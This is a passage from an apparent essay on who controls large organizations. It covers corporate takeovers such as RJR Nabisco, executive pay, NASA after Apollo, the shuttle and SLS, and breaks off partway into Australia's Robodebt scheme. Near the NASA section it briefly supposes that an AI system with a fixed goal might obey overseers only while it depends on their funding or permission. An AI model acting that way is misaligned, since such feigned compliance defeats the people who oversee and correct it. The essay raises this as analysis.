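RJR Nabisco, which made Winston cigarettes and Oreo cookies, was the kind of company Galbraith thought was safe. It was one of the twenty largest industrial companies in the United States and earned more than $1 billion in 1987. In October 1988 its chief executive, F. Ross Johnson, and a group of colleagues proposed to buy it with a great deal of borrowed money. According to Buyouts Insider's *A Look Back At The Largest LBO Ever*, they offered $75 a share, or $17 billion. KKR soon offered $90, and after little more than a month of bidding it won with $109 a share, or about $25 billion. The Los Angeles Times (1990) calculated that this was 53 per cent above the shares' highest price before the bidding, which was therefore about $71.

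A committee of five directors ran the auction. The Los Angeles Times' *RJR Deal May Set New Standards for Outside Directors* explained that they hired their own lawyers and bankers because the Delaware courts had spelled out how a board must show that it is impartial. Johnson had made a point of treating his directors lavishly, but CNN Money (1989) found no sign that any of them helped him. His last offer was nominally higher than KKR's, but both included securities of uncertain value, and the two bids were nearly equal. The committee sided with the shareholders. "You either play with the managers or you play with the shareholders," said Martin Davis, one of its members.

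Johnson's own terms had also caused a scandal. He told the committee that management groups often received 8 to 19 per cent of a company in such deals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *RJR Managers Catch Heat Over Takeover Tactics*. An adviser said the most generous terms reported in the press came from a draft the group had dropped.

The first bid implies that there were about 227 million shares, so the auction raised the price by roughly $7.7 billion. Without a rival bidder, the shareholders might have sold the company to its managers for the lower price. KKR may have paid too much, however, since its investors earned very little on the deal. The increase therefore can't be taken as a measure of how badly Johnson had run the company or how much he had tried to keep for himself.

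Johnson himself put the company up for sale, so a defender of Galbraith could argue that the attack came from inside. But Johnson could not control what happened next, and he was trying to become a large owner, which is not how Galbraith expected a senior manager to behave. Henry Kravis of KKR got rid of Johnson and recruited Louis Gerstner from American Express to replace him, as Fortune's *The New Siege at RJR Nabisco* (1993) recounts. Two months earlier, KKR had owned hardly any of the company, which was large and profitable.

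### How large the wave was

RJR Nabisco was the largest of many deals in the period. By the end of 1985, 82 of the 454 publicly traded companies on *Fortune*'s 1980 list of the 500 largest had sold themselves to another company or to their own managers. Gerald Davis and two fellow sociologists, Kristina Diekmann and Catherine Tinsley, found that over the decade more than a quarter of the 500 received a takeover bid and about a third disappeared as independent companies.

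*The Value of Corporate Takeovers* classified 1,158 companies by what happened to them between January 1980 and July 1988. It found that 19.7 per cent were targets of hostile bids, successful or not, and 20.7 per cent were targets of friendly ones. Writers often say that nearly half of all major American companies received a bid in the 1980s, which is about right only if friendly bids are counted.

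Even Gulf Oil, one of the ten largest industrial companies of 1976, was not safe from raiders. The investor T. Boone Pickens, who ran a much smaller oil company, bought a large stake in Gulf and demanded changes. In 1984 Gulf's managers escaped him by selling the company to Chevron for $13.2 billion. Galbraith's claim held for a few of the very largest companies, such as General Motors, Exxon and IBM, which no raider took over, but it failed for companies only a little smaller.

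High interest rates, which James K. Galbraith blamed for breaking the old system, are only part of the explanation. They hurt industrial companies, but they also made borrowing more expensive, and the largest debt-financed deals came after rates had fallen well below their peak. Another cause was the growth of pension and investment funds, which owned less than 30 per cent of American company shares in 1980 and more than half by 1996. Their professional managers, who were replacing the scattered small shareholders Means had counted in 1929, had little loyalty to a company's executives and would sell large blocks of shares to whoever paid most.

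### Did managers sacrifice profit for growth?

Takeovers show that managers could lose control of their companies, but they don't show how managers had used that control. Galbraith expected managers to give up some profit for faster growth. Demsetz (1974), in *Searching for the New Industrial State*, tested this on 70 companies, 30 very large and 40 chosen at random. For each company, he took the average yearly growth in sales from 1958 to 1970 and subtracted the average yearly return on shareholders' money. A high figure would suggest that managers had put growth first. He then checked whether the figure was higher in companies that fitted Galbraith's description, such as being large, advertising heavily, using a lot of machinery or selling weapons to the government.

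Demsetz's tests produced 24 results that could have supported Galbraith's theory. He noted that a few should have done so by chance alone, but none did. In some of them, larger companies and heavier advertisers put less weight on growth. He also checked whether planning had made employment steadier in 375 industries, and found that it was less steady where a few companies dominated. In earlier work he had found that the shares of 13 leading defence contractors were about 21 per cent riskier than randomly chosen ones, although Galbraith had called weapons a nearly riskless business.

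The results on stability and defence are damaging. The growth test is weaker, because it may have measured the wrong thing. Monissen (1975), in *Economics and the Public Purpose*, objected that maximizing the growth rate of sales is not the same as maximizing sales over time. A company that always sells 45 units when 40 would earn the most profit has higher sales every year, but its sales need not grow any faster, so Demsetz's figure would miss the extra sales. Companies with good opportunities also tend to have both high growth and high profits, which makes the difference between the two hard to interpret.

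### What managers stood to lose

Jensen and Murphy (1990), in *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives*, estimated that a chief executive's wealth changed by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth, counting pay, options, shares and the risk of dismissal. Most of this came from shares the executive already owned. An executive who wasted $10 million of the shareholders' money would therefore lose about $32,500, which he might accept in exchange for a more pleasant head office.

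By the same estimate, however, a 10 per cent fall in the share price of a company worth $10 billion would cost its chief executive $3.25 million. The estimate therefore fits Galbraith's picture of managers with little reason to avoid small wastes, but not the idea that they could ignore a collapse in the share price.

*CEO Incentives* (Jensen and Murphy, 1990) argued that how companies paid executives mattered more than how much. Boards took the advice, but they also raised the amount. Shares and options grew from less than a fifth of a typical chief executive's pay in 1980 to almost half in 1994. A 1993 tax law encouraged the shift by limiting deductions for executive pay above $1 million unless it depended on performance. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, had opposed hostile takeovers for years. In 1997, when its members had a lot to gain from rising share prices,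 it declared that the paramount duty of managers and boards was to shareholders.

### Managers who were left alone

As investors learned to take over companies, managers asked state legislatures for protection. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty states passed laws that made it much harder for a bidder to merge with a company or sell its assets for several years unless the board had agreed in advance. Executives of the bus company Greyhound practically wrote Arizona's version. This gives some support to Galbraith's view that managers of large companies could usually get help from the state when their independence was at risk.

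Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used these laws to study what managers do when they feel safe from takeover. The laws applied to companies incorporated in a state, wherever their factories were. Two New York factories, one owned by a company incorporated in Delaware and the other by a company incorporated in California, would face the same local recession, but only the first would be affected when Delaware passed its law in 1988. The economists made such comparisons using 224,188 yearly records of American factories from 1976 to 1995.

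In the protected companies, wages rose by about 1 per cent for production workers and about 4 per cent for white-collar staff. Managers closed fewer old factories, but they also opened fewer new ones, and their companies did not grow. Productivity and the return on capital fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that many managers would rather avoid difficult decisions than expand their companies.

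This supports only part of Galbraith's theory. Managers and specialists who were safe from shareholders did favor their own group, and white-collar staff got larger raises, as one would expect if the technostructure had a say in how a company spends its money. But Galbraith had also expected them to use their safety to expand their companies, and they did not.

In *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller refined the finding. After the laws passed, performance fell and wages and overheads rose only in industries with little competition. So customers who can buy from somebody else, and not only shareholders, can discipline managers, as General Motors had found.

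Later critics doubted that the laws had changed much. Delaware's highest court had already approved the "poison pill" in 1985, a plan that makes a takeover ruinously expensive by letting every shareholder except the hostile bidder buy new shares cheaply. In 2016 the legal scholars Emiliano Catan and Marcel Kahan argued that a board with this defence hardly needed a state law as well. In 2017 Matthew Cain, Stephen McKeon and Steven Solomon examined fifty years of hostile bids and found that laws of this type had no discernible effect on their number. If the laws did not make managers safer, something else must explain why wages rose and fewer factories opened and closed.

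Some evidence suggests that the laws did matter. Share prices fell by about half a per cent on average when news of anti-takeover laws appeared, so investors seem to have thought they were important. Bertrand and Mullainathan also checked whether wages had started to rise before the laws passed, and found almost no change. Their method sometimes used companies that were already protected as the comparison group, which can distort the estimate if a law's effects build up over time. The effect on wages did build up, but this would probably lead the method to understate it. It is plausible that secure managers want a quiet life, but the evidence depends on laws that may not have made them much more secure.

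### Who was in control afterwards

Many economists believe that shareholders regained control of their companies. The RJR Nabisco auction, the growth of pay in shares and the more frequent dismissal of chief executives in the early 1990s support this view. But raiders rarely kept the companies they bought. Bhagat, Shleifer and Vishny (1990) found that most of the assets acquired in hostile takeovers went to other companies in the same industry. Only 20 per cent were still with raiders, investment firms or buyout teams after two or three years.

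An oil field taken from one large oil company usually ended up with another, where a different group of engineers and managers ran it. The Nation says that the technostructure controlled the corporate economy of the 1990s as much as before. That is probably true of daily decisions, since owners such as KKR had no expertise in making cookies. But the new owners could decide how much cash the company had to produce and which divisions to sell. Specialists can keep control of the work while losing control of its goals, though Galbraith had treated the two as almost the same.

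Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried thought the managers had won. In *Pay without Performance* (2004), they argued that chief executives have great influence over the directors who set their pay, because directors want to keep their seats. The main limit on pay is public anger, so boards prefer pay that is hard to see, such as generous pensions. Ordinary stock options also paid executives when the whole market rose, even if their own company did worse than its rivals.

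Some executives cheated. Randall Heron and Erik Lie estimated that 29 per cent of the companies that gave options to top executives between 1996 and 2005 had manipulated the grants at some point, usually by backdating them to a day when the share price was low. Even the leading advocates of pay in shares became alarmed. Jensen, Murphy and Wruck described how managers adjust their reported earnings to match analysts' forecasts, and thought managers and analysts almost seemed to be colluding at investors' expense.

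High pay does not always mean that managers control the board, however. Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier calculated in 2008 that chief executives' pay had risen about sixfold since 1980, roughly in line with the value of large companies, as it would if companies were competing for a few people they thought exceptional. Buyout firms watch their companies' managers closely and can dismiss them at will, yet they also give them large stakes. Bebchuk and Fried are most convincing about the hidden and badly designed parts of pay, since owners who controlled pay would have no reason to hide any of it from themselves.

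Dan Davies, a former bank analyst, thinks control passed to nobody. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), he draws on Stafford Beer, a British management theorist who studied how organizations handle more information than any person could. Managers have to ignore most of what happens around them. Under the doctrine of shareholder value, they could ignore anything that did not affect returns, and heavy debt left them little choice, because they had to pay the interest regardless. People who lose their jobs as a result have nobody to argue with, because the executive blames the market and the fund manager who sold the shares was only following a forecast. Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that leaves no one answerable for a decision.

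A survey of 401 financial executives by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal (2005) supports part of this. About 80 per cent said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and more than half would delay a new project even if it meant a small loss of value. To please the stock market, they would do things they believed would make the company worth less, which no owner would ask for. This is close to Winner's reverse adaptation, with the share price in place of the test score.

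But a share price influences executives only indirectly, because boards tie their pay to it and a low price invites a takeover bid. Directors, legislators and judges made the rules behind this and could change them, as thirty states did. Davies has described a way of avoiding responsibility more than a company that nobody could control.

### How long it took, and who gained

About fifty years passed between Berle and Means's book and the first takeovers that frightened the managers of the largest companies. Shareholders had the legal right to elect directors throughout, but they lacked somebody who would gain enough personally to organize a revolt and could borrow enough to pay for it. Once such people existed, RJR Nabisco changed hands in a few months. Hostile bids became much rarer after 1990, as courts and legislatures helped boards resist them.

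Most shareholders who regained control gave it up at once, because accepting a takeover bid meant selling their shares. CNN Money called RJR Nabisco's stockholders the only unambiguous winners in its takeover. The company's bondholders lost heavily because its new debts made their bonds much riskier. One of them, the insurer MetLife, sued and lost. Open Casebook's *Metropolitan Life Ins. Co. v. RJR Nabisco Inc* notes that the creditors lost billions without any say in the deal, while courts in the same years required boards to get shareholders a good price.

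Employees had no vote either. If protection from takeovers raised wages, the threat of takeovers must have been holding them down, and some of the shareholders' gains came out of employees' pay. Many employees also had pensions invested in shares, but rarely enough to make up for losing a job.

### Index funds and founders

Ownership has since become concentrated again through index funds, which Berle and Means did not foresee. These funds buy shares in every company on a list and charge very low fees. Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated in 2019 that the three largest index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, cast about a quarter of the votes at companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

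These firms have the kind of voting power that Rockefeller would have wanted in 1929, but much less reason to use it. If a fund manager holds $10 billion of a company's shares for its clients and raises their value by 1 per cent through a long fight with the board, the clients gain $100 million. At a fee of 0.05 per cent, the firm earns an extra $50,000 a year. Fund managers, like the managers of the companies they invest in, act for people who cannot easily watch them.

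Large index funds do sometimes decide a contest for board seats. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small investment firm with about 0.02 per cent of ExxonMobil's shares, won three seats on the company's board because the large index funds supported some of the firm's candidates. The funds' power has become a political issue. In February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, warned that large investors who pressed companies too hard might have to follow the stricter disclosure rules for those seeking control. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting companies while they worked out what they could still say.

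Many technology founders never gave up control. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of Meta but has about 60 per cent of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. No raider can remove him, so Meta is a useful test of Davies's argument. The share price influenced Zuckerberg but did not control him. When it fell by almost two thirds in 2022, he cut about 21,000 jobs over the following months, as a manager who feared removal might have done. But he kept spending more than $10 billion a year on virtual reality, which many investors wanted him to stop.

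Elon Musk has had to ask Tesla's shareholders for their votes. In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled his 2018 pay deal, worth about $56 billion, because she found that he had too much influence over the directors who approved it. Tesla then moved its legal home to Texas. In November 2025 more than three quarters of the votes cast were for a new package that could give him shares worth up to $1 trillion. Musk had said he was uncomfortable building a "robot army" if shareholders could later remove him. In December 2025 Delaware's highest court restored the 2018 deal. Bebchuk and Fried's theory fits the board's behaviour in 2018, but it explains the later votes less easily, because the shareholders had been told about the problem and still wanted to keep him.

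Hostile bids still happen. In December 2025 Paramount Skydance offered $30 a share for Warner Bros. Discovery, whose board had just agreed to sell its film studios and streaming service to Netflix. The board refused at first, but Paramount raised its offer to $31 in February 2026, and Netflix withdrew. Warner's shareholders got more money because they could threaten to overrule their managers, much as RJR Nabisco's shareholders had. The family of Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, controls Paramount, whose own public shareholders have no votes.

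## NASA after the Moon landings and Winner's autonomous technology

Langdon Winner used the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), which landed the first people on the Moon in July 1969, as an example of an organization that had done what people built it to do and then went looking for other work. NASA has no shares, so nobody can make a hostile bid for it, but the president and Congress can cut its budget or close it. It is a good test of Winner's theory because politicians had this authority and sometimes wanted to stop the agency.

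Winner thought that Ellul, Mumford and others shared a theory that none of them had set out clearly. He complained that some of Ellul's arguments were "nonfalsifiable", and he tried to turn the group's general alarm into a hypothesis about how large systems acquire their goals. Political scientists usually asked who governs, but Winner also asked whether technical systems have requirements that anybody in office would have to meet.

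### How a system comes to manage its own purpose

Winner started from the technological imperative, the idea that a technology works only if people supply the conditions it needs, and that those conditions have further requirements. Cars need fuel, repair shops and roads. A shortage of hearts arose only when surgeons began to transplant them. Once people depend on a technology, meeting its needs looks like common sense, and he thought anyone who questioned whether a city needed more power stations would seem malicious or mad.

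The rest of the argument concerns very large systems, which engineers built by joining devices and organizations that had once worked separately. The parts of such a system depend on one another, and the whole depends on outside suppliers and customers. A failure in one place can stop everything, so managers try to control whatever the system depends on through what Galbraith called planning.

A system also depends on the people who decide what it is for. Voters who can change their minds about nuclear power are as dangerous to a company with a half-built reactor as an unreliable uranium supplier, so its managers have the same reason to influence the voters as to secure the uranium. Galbraith had made a similar argument about customers. Winner extended it to every source of goals, including legislatures, and concluded that systems beyond a certain size can no longer risk letting other people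 set their purposes independently.

However, managers may have every reason to control the people who set their goals and still lack the power to do it. Knowing how often they succeed requires evidence, since the logic establishes only that they have a motive.

Winner often writes that a system "decides" or "seeks" something, which invites Leo Marx's objection to treating abstractions as if they could act. But Winner explains that he uses "system" to mean a large body of people and equipment, with the people thinking and acting throughout.

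### Five patterns of reverse adaptation

Winner described five ways the people who run a system can fit its purposes to its needs. He took the first, control of markets, from Galbraith, along with examples such as General Motors and U.S. Steel. The second was control of the politicians and regulators who are supposed to supervise the system. Railways, oil companies and utilities had long done this, and Winner wrote that the Food and Drug Administration regularly let food companies use untested additives. He thought the best examples were public bodies such as the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and harbours and could largely write its own instructions.

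In the third pattern, an organization that has finished its task or outlived it looks for a new mission. Winner's main example was NASA, but he also mentioned Boeing, Lockheed and the supersonic airliner. In the fourth pattern, an organization shapes people's needs, mostly through advertising. In his view, the resulting wants are real, but a man who says he must have an automatic garage door opener wants it largely because a manufacturer needed him to.

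The last pattern is finding a crisis. When support for new weapons weakened, Winner wrote, the Department of Defense would announce a "gap" between American and foreign forces. Energy companies announced shortages. Outsiders could see the shortage, but they seldom had the information to ask what had caused it or whether there was another remedy. Power companies spent millions advertising electrical appliances while they warned of an energy crisis.

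The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a strong example of this pattern. Air Force officers predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, but in September 1961 American intelligence estimated that it had between ten and twenty-five. The energy crisis is a weaker example, because the Arab oil embargo of 1973 and federal limits on the price of natural gas caused real shortages. Winner allowed that a shortage might be real, but announcing a real shortage is hardly evidence of manipulation.

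### NASA before and after Apollo

Winner hypothesized that if society regards a system as important, and the system needs a new purpose to survive, society will support that purpose whatever its real value. In the 1970s NASA was proposing a space shuttle, new kinds of aircraft, flights to the planets and colonies in space. Winner thought the underlying argument for these projects was always that the aerospace "team" should stay together.

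The team had grown quickly after President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in 1961. According to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, NASA had 10,000 civil servants in 1960 and 36,000 by 1966, while its contractors' staff grew from 36,500 to 376,700 by 1965.

Politicians began to shrink this workforce well before the first Moon landing. NASA's history of its Apollo engineers says President Johnson's economic advisers persuaded him in 1965 to limit space spending, because they feared the Vietnam War and his social programmes would cause runaway inflation. *American Space Programme Diminishes*, a newspaper report from April 1968, put the year's spending at $4.8 billion, down from $5.9 billion in 1966. Employment had fallen from 420,000 to fewer than 300,000 and was dropping by 4,000 a month. Wernher von Braun, who directed the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama,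 warned that the country was "dismantling the high competence" of his team.

NASA had already started to look for more work. Late in 1965 it set up the Apollo Applications Program to find further uses for its Moon rockets. *Between a Rocket and a Hard Place*, a history of the Marshall center, says this raised hopes of 1,500 to 2,000 new jobs there. The programme eventually produced one space station, Skylab, which three crews visited in 1973 and 1974.

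So NASA did what Winner described, but with little success. In 1974 it spent about $3.3 billion, little more than a third of what it spent in 1966, adjusted for inflation. *Space Organizations Part 1* puts its share of the federal budget at nearly 4 per cent in 1965, and ten years later it was about 1 per cent.

Contractors bore most of the cuts. At Kennedy Space Center in Florida, the number of people working on Apollo launches halved between 1968 and the middle of 1970, but Apollo Explorer's *Moonport* notes that the number of civil servants at the centre fell only from 2,920 to 2,880 in the 1970 budget year. Something similar happened after the shuttle stopped flying in 2011. According to The Space Report, NASA had 17,731 employees at the start of the 2015 budget year, only 5.4 per cent fewer than in 2011.

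Whether the system survived Apollo therefore depends on what counts as the system. NASA itself still exists, with about half the staff it had in 1966, but the huge network of contractors, which better fits Winner's description of a large technical system, mostly broke up once the Moon rockets were built.

### The choice of the shuttle

In September 1969 an official task group recommended that NASA aim to send people to Mars. President Nixon replied almost six months later that space had to compete with other national priorities. In May 1971 the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget, proposed limiting NASA to $3.2 billion a year.

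Heppenheimer (1999), in *The Space Shuttle Decision*, describes how engineers redesigned the shuttle to lower its development cost. They had planned a winged spacecraft that would ride part of the way to orbit on a second winged vehicle, with both returning to Earth to fly again. They made the spacecraft smaller by moving its fuel into a disposable tank. This and other changes cut the estimated cost of development from at least $10 billion to about $5.5 billion.

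Budget officials still doubted that the shuttle was worth building, and one of their economists argued that the existing Titan III rocket was better value. In December 1971 Nixon accepted their advice to build a smaller shuttle that could carry 30,000 pounds, less than half of what NASA wanted. James Fletcher, the head of NASA, told the budget officials that he needed at least 45,000 pounds, though he and his deputy had privately agreed that they could accept 40,000.

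*The Space Shuttle Decision* quotes William Lilly, NASA's budget chief, on how he handled the budget office. He told his staff that every answer to the office's questions had to go through him, and he admitted that NASA did some studies to prove the budget officials wrong. On 3 January 1972 George Shultz, who ran the budget office, overruled his staff and chose the full-size shuttle. By Lilly's account, Shultz had just telephoned Oskar Morgenstern, an economist whose firm had studied the shuttle for NASA, and NASA had made sure Morgenstern was well prepared.

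If Lilly is right, NASA limited what its supervisors could learn and also prepared the expert they relied on. But he was recalling the telephone call more than ten years later. Fletcher's deputy, the only participant who wrote about the meeting soon afterwards, said only that Shultz agreed with NASA. Another official remembered that Shultz had spent many hours on the planning studies himself.

The White House had also tried to find other work for the aerospace industry. In July 1971 it asked fifteen agencies for ideas, and Nixon put William Magruder, who had run the cancelled supersonic airliner programme, in charge. The proposals included fast trains in the Northeast and two-way television. By Christmas the effort had nearly ended. The trains alone involved several thousand local governments, a bankrupt railway and its unions, while a spacecraft needed mostly companies and laboratories that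 already worked together. The winning goal was the one existing organizations could most easily meet, which is a warning sign of reverse adaptation. However, a White House official who attended the meetings said nobody had weighed the two programmes against each other.

NASA expected each flight of the full-size shuttle to cost $7.7 million, or roughly $40 million in 2010 prices. In 2011 Roger Pielke and Radford Byerly calculated that the shuttle had cost about $1.5 billion a flight. Their figure includes development costs and NASA's does not, but this explains only a small part of the difference.

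The shuttle is therefore good evidence for Winner's hypothesis, because the government adopted a purpose that kept NASA going and got far less from it than the agency had promised. But the government made NASA halve the price first and refused to pay for Mars. Nixon also had his own reasons, since he loved the company of astronauts and, in an election year, wanted to help an industry that was losing jobs.

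### The rocket that Congress kept

In 2010 President Obama proposed to cancel NASA's programme for returning people to the Moon. Congress agreed to cancel most of it but ordered the agency to build a very large rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), using existing contracts, workers and equipment where practicable. Congress wanted the rocket ready by the end of 2016, but it first flew in November 2022.

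*Reshaping our return to the moon* reported in May 2025 that the White House wanted to retire the rocket and its crew capsule after two more flights and to cancel Gateway, a space station planned for lunar orbit. FOX 35 Orlando's *Trump administration grounds Artemis Program beyond Artemis III in budget proposal* put the rocket's cost at about $4 billion a launch. The same budget would have cut NASA's funding by 24 per cent. Roulette's *Trump space budget would cancel NASA rocket, lunar station* noted that it also favoured the Mars plans that Elon Musk, the head of the rival rocket company SpaceX, had been promoting.

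Congress responded in July by putting $7.42 billion for exploration into a tax law. A House Science Committee hearing paper shows $1.025 billion of this going to SLS in the 2027 budget year and $750 million to Gateway. In April 2026 the rocket sent four astronauts around the Moon, farther from Earth than anyone had ever been. About a week before the launch, NASA asked Boeing's competitors what they could offer for later trips, according to Fortune (2026).

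By June 2026 NASA planned to cancel or repurpose parts of the system. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026) lists four, with contracts worth $5.9 billion, including a more powerful upper stage for SLS, a launch tower and the living quarters for Gateway. The administration wanted to turn Gateway into the foundation of a Moon base, so that equipment has a new mission too. Yet the White House had also requested a 15.5 per cent increase in the budget line that covers SLS, its capsule and their ground equipment.

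Presidents of both parties had tried to drop large parts of the programme, but members of Congress, many of them from states with space jobs, repeatedly protected it. Winner described a similar pattern in the aircraft industry. He wrote that aircraft companies need contracts and cities such as Los Angeles and Seattle need the companies, so people conclude that the nation needs the aircraft. But Seymour Melman could have named the people responsible, the legislators who secured jobs for their voters. Several presidents were unable to control SLS, but Congress could have stopped it in any year by refusing to fund it.

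### Many systems and no centre

Ellul expected technical progress to end with the state in command of everything. He noted that separate electricity networks cost more to run than connected ones, so engineers connect them. He thought the same reasoning would apply to every technique until a single planner coordinated them all.

Winner accepted the early steps of the argument that large organizations would join into one centrally planned system, but not the last step. He argued that shortly before that point there would be a number of very large organizations, each able to protect itself and with good reason to keep a central planner out. They would seek money and favourable rules from the state without giving it control of their affairs.

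The shuttle's history later gave his argument some support. NASA wanted the shuttle to launch nearly all American satellites, including military ones. The Air Force had helped to justify the shuttle's size, but in 1985 it won permission to buy its own rockets, over NASA's objections. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, the Air Force moved most of its satellites to those rockets.

Winner also rejected the idea that technical experts would become a ruling class. Politicians and voters with no technical training can see that a city needs electricity and jobs, and he thought anyone in power would have to take much the same steps to maintain large technical systems. His most ambitious example was Lenin, who wrote in 1917 of a state governed by ordinary workers. A year later Lenin wanted Russia to adopt the American engineer Frederick Taylor's methods of analysing and standardizing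 factory work, although he thought capitalists used them brutally. But Russia was also poor and at war, and a party that wanted to stay in power had other reasons to value obedience.

NASA's history counts against this part of the theory. Kennedy decided to go to the Moon, Johnson and Nixon cut the programme, and no technical requirement explains why they chose differently. A defender of Winner could answer that politicians were able to cut NASA because people do not depend on it as they depend on electricity. This is a fair reply, but it means that Winner chose a poor example when he used NASA to illustrate his theory.

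### What would count against the theory

Winner conceded that his five patterns are not universal. People do sometimes choose a purpose first and then find the means, and he claimed only that reverse adaptation would become more important as large systems spread. This makes the theory easier to believe but harder to refute, because a supporter can say that NASA changed its purpose to survive whenever it wins a new project, and can call it an exception whenever politicians cancel one. Winner suggested measuring how much of the federal budget fits his account rather than the ordinary one, but he did not try it. The measurement would be hard to make, since one researcher could count the shuttle as Nixon's choice and another as NASA's invention.

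An agency's survival is weak evidence that it changed its purpose to stay open, because it may still have its original job to do. In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman reported that 148 of the 175 federal organizations that existed in 1923 were still there fifty years later. David Lewis found in 2002 that more than half of the agencies he studied, all founded after the Second World War, had ended by 1997. Neither count shows how many agencies changed their purpose to survive.

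A fairer test would list organizations that had a definite task before looking at what became of them. During the Second World War, the Office of Price Administration, where Galbraith controlled American prices, employed tens of thousands of people, but it closed in 1947. The laboratories and factories of the Manhattan Project passed to a new Atomic Energy Commission and went on making bombs. The price controllers had many enemies in business and few contractors whose income depended on them, while the bomb makers had the support of the armed forces. Two cases can't settle this, but together with SLS they suggest that powerful outside allies protect an organization better than its size does.

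### Keeping a goal and trading one

Winner's theory and the thesis of instrumental convergence both predict that a powerful system will protect itself and gather resources. Bostrom's agent does so to achieve its final goal, whereas in Winner's account the people who run a system change its goal when the old one no longer keeps the system going.

NASA's managers badly wanted the shuttle, because without a new project they would have had to break up much of the agency. A machine whose only final goal was a Moon landing would have had no use for a shuttle after July 1969, just as an agent whose only goal was to defeat polio would have had little reason to take up birth defects.

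NASA may never have traded its goal, if its real goal was to send people into space and the Moon was only one destination. Fletcher rejected the 30,000-pound shuttle partly because he thought it could not support a crewed space station. But crewed flights also kept NASA's largest centres busy, so both theories predict his refusal. Telling the theories apart would require a president to offer the agency a secure budget on condition that it gave up astronauts, and no president has done so.

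The difference affects how outsiders can keep control. If an organization is willing to change its goals, legislators can redirect it by funding the work they want, although they can't rely on its managers to keep to its founding purpose. An AI system with a fixed final goal would keep pursuing that goal, even if its designers had stated it wrongly. It might also accept new instructions only while it needed the legislators' money or permission.

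## Australia's Robodebt scheme and responsibility in automated administration

Several presidents failed to cancel NASA's rocket, but the members of Congress who saved it were easy to identify. Langdon Winner thought that other large systems were so complicated that nobody could say who had decided what. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of this idea. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used it to demand money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients without legal authority. A Royal Commission, a powerful kind of public inquiry, investigated the scheme. According to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the government gave the commission more than 958,000 documents and 115 witnesses appeared.

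### Lost control and disguised choice

Winner argued that specialists each understand a small part of a modern system and must take the rest on faith. Computers make this worse because they hide work that clerks used to do in the open. When something goes wrong, everyone has an excuse. After American soldiers massacred civilians at My Lai in Vietnam, Lieutenant William Calley's lawyers argued that he was a minor part of a vast army, while senior officers said they had been too far away to know what was happening. Winner observed that closeness and distance had both become excuses, so everyone was safe "except the victims".

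Winner's chapter covers two different situations, however. One is lost control, in which the person in charge wants to change course but does not know how. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm tried to stop the German army's advance in the west a few hours after he had set it in motion. His chief of staff told him that nobody could change the plan, and the Kaiser did not know enough about the plan to overrule him. Winner notes evidence that the army could in fact have stopped.

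Winner's last example is "plausible deniability", in which officials arrange not to receive information so that they can later say truthfully that they did not know. They choose not to know and use a complicated organization to hide that choice.

Losing control of a system and disguising a choice as a loss of control can look the same from outside, since in both cases nobody accepts responsibility. But someone who has lost control has every reason to use a clear warning, while someone who is disguising a choice will try to stop it from spreading.

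### How the scheme invented debts

The Department of Human Services ran Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law. The law based most benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed only what each employer had paid over a longer period, often the whole year. Human Services compared these records with what people had told Centrelink and wrote to those whose figures did not match. If they did not send payslips or bank statements, which could be several years old, the department spread their income evenly over the period and calculated a debt.

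Suppose a student works for half the year, earning $2,000 a fortnight and claiming nothing. For the other half she studies, earns nothing and receives a benefit of $550 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight. (The real rules were slightly more complicated.) Her total earnings of $26,000 average $1,000 a fortnight over the year. At that income her benefit would fall by $450, to $100.

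| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights of work | Wages of $2,000, no benefit | Wages of $1,000, no benefit |
| 13 fortnights of study | No wages, benefit of $550 | Wages of $1,000, benefit should have been $100 |
| Debt | $0 | 13 × $450 = $5,850 |

The department could also add a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring her bill to $6,435.

Averaging would also understate what some dishonest people owed. If another student secretly earned $1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, and nothing for the rest of the year, she would owe $5,850. Averaging would put her income at $500 a fortnight and her debt at only $2,600.

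Human Services knew how inaccurate the method was. In its own 2014 analysis, just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023), a guide to the Royal Commission's findings. ANU Reporter recounts that Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who studied the data for the Commission, found that almost nobody on benefits who had earnings was paid the same amount all year.

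Jones, in *Fearful and forceless*, puts the total at $1.73 billion in debts against 433,000 people. One of them, Felicity de Somerville, told Michael West Media that Centrelink took $11,500 from her bank account in 2017 without warning (*'Grossly disappointing'*, 2026). For a time, the department's letters did not include a phone number.

The error predated the online system, which started in July 2016. Staff had averaged incomes by hand in the scheme's first year. Automation made the error much more common, because the department could send about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many as it had previously sent in a year. In early 2017 the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, brought back a manual step before any averaging. The debts were still unlawful, because the staff doing this step had to apply the same rule.

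### What the officials knew

The idea came from middle-ranking officials at Human Services who were not lawyers and had misread a section of the law. In 2014 a lawyer at Social Services advised that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the legislation, and in January 2015 Social Services told Human Services of its objections. Human Services responded by removing words such as "averaging" from its draft. In February Scott Morrison, the minister for social services, signed a brief stating that the plan required a change in the law. A month later his cabinet colleagues received a proposal that did not mention averaging and stated that the way the department assessed income would not change.

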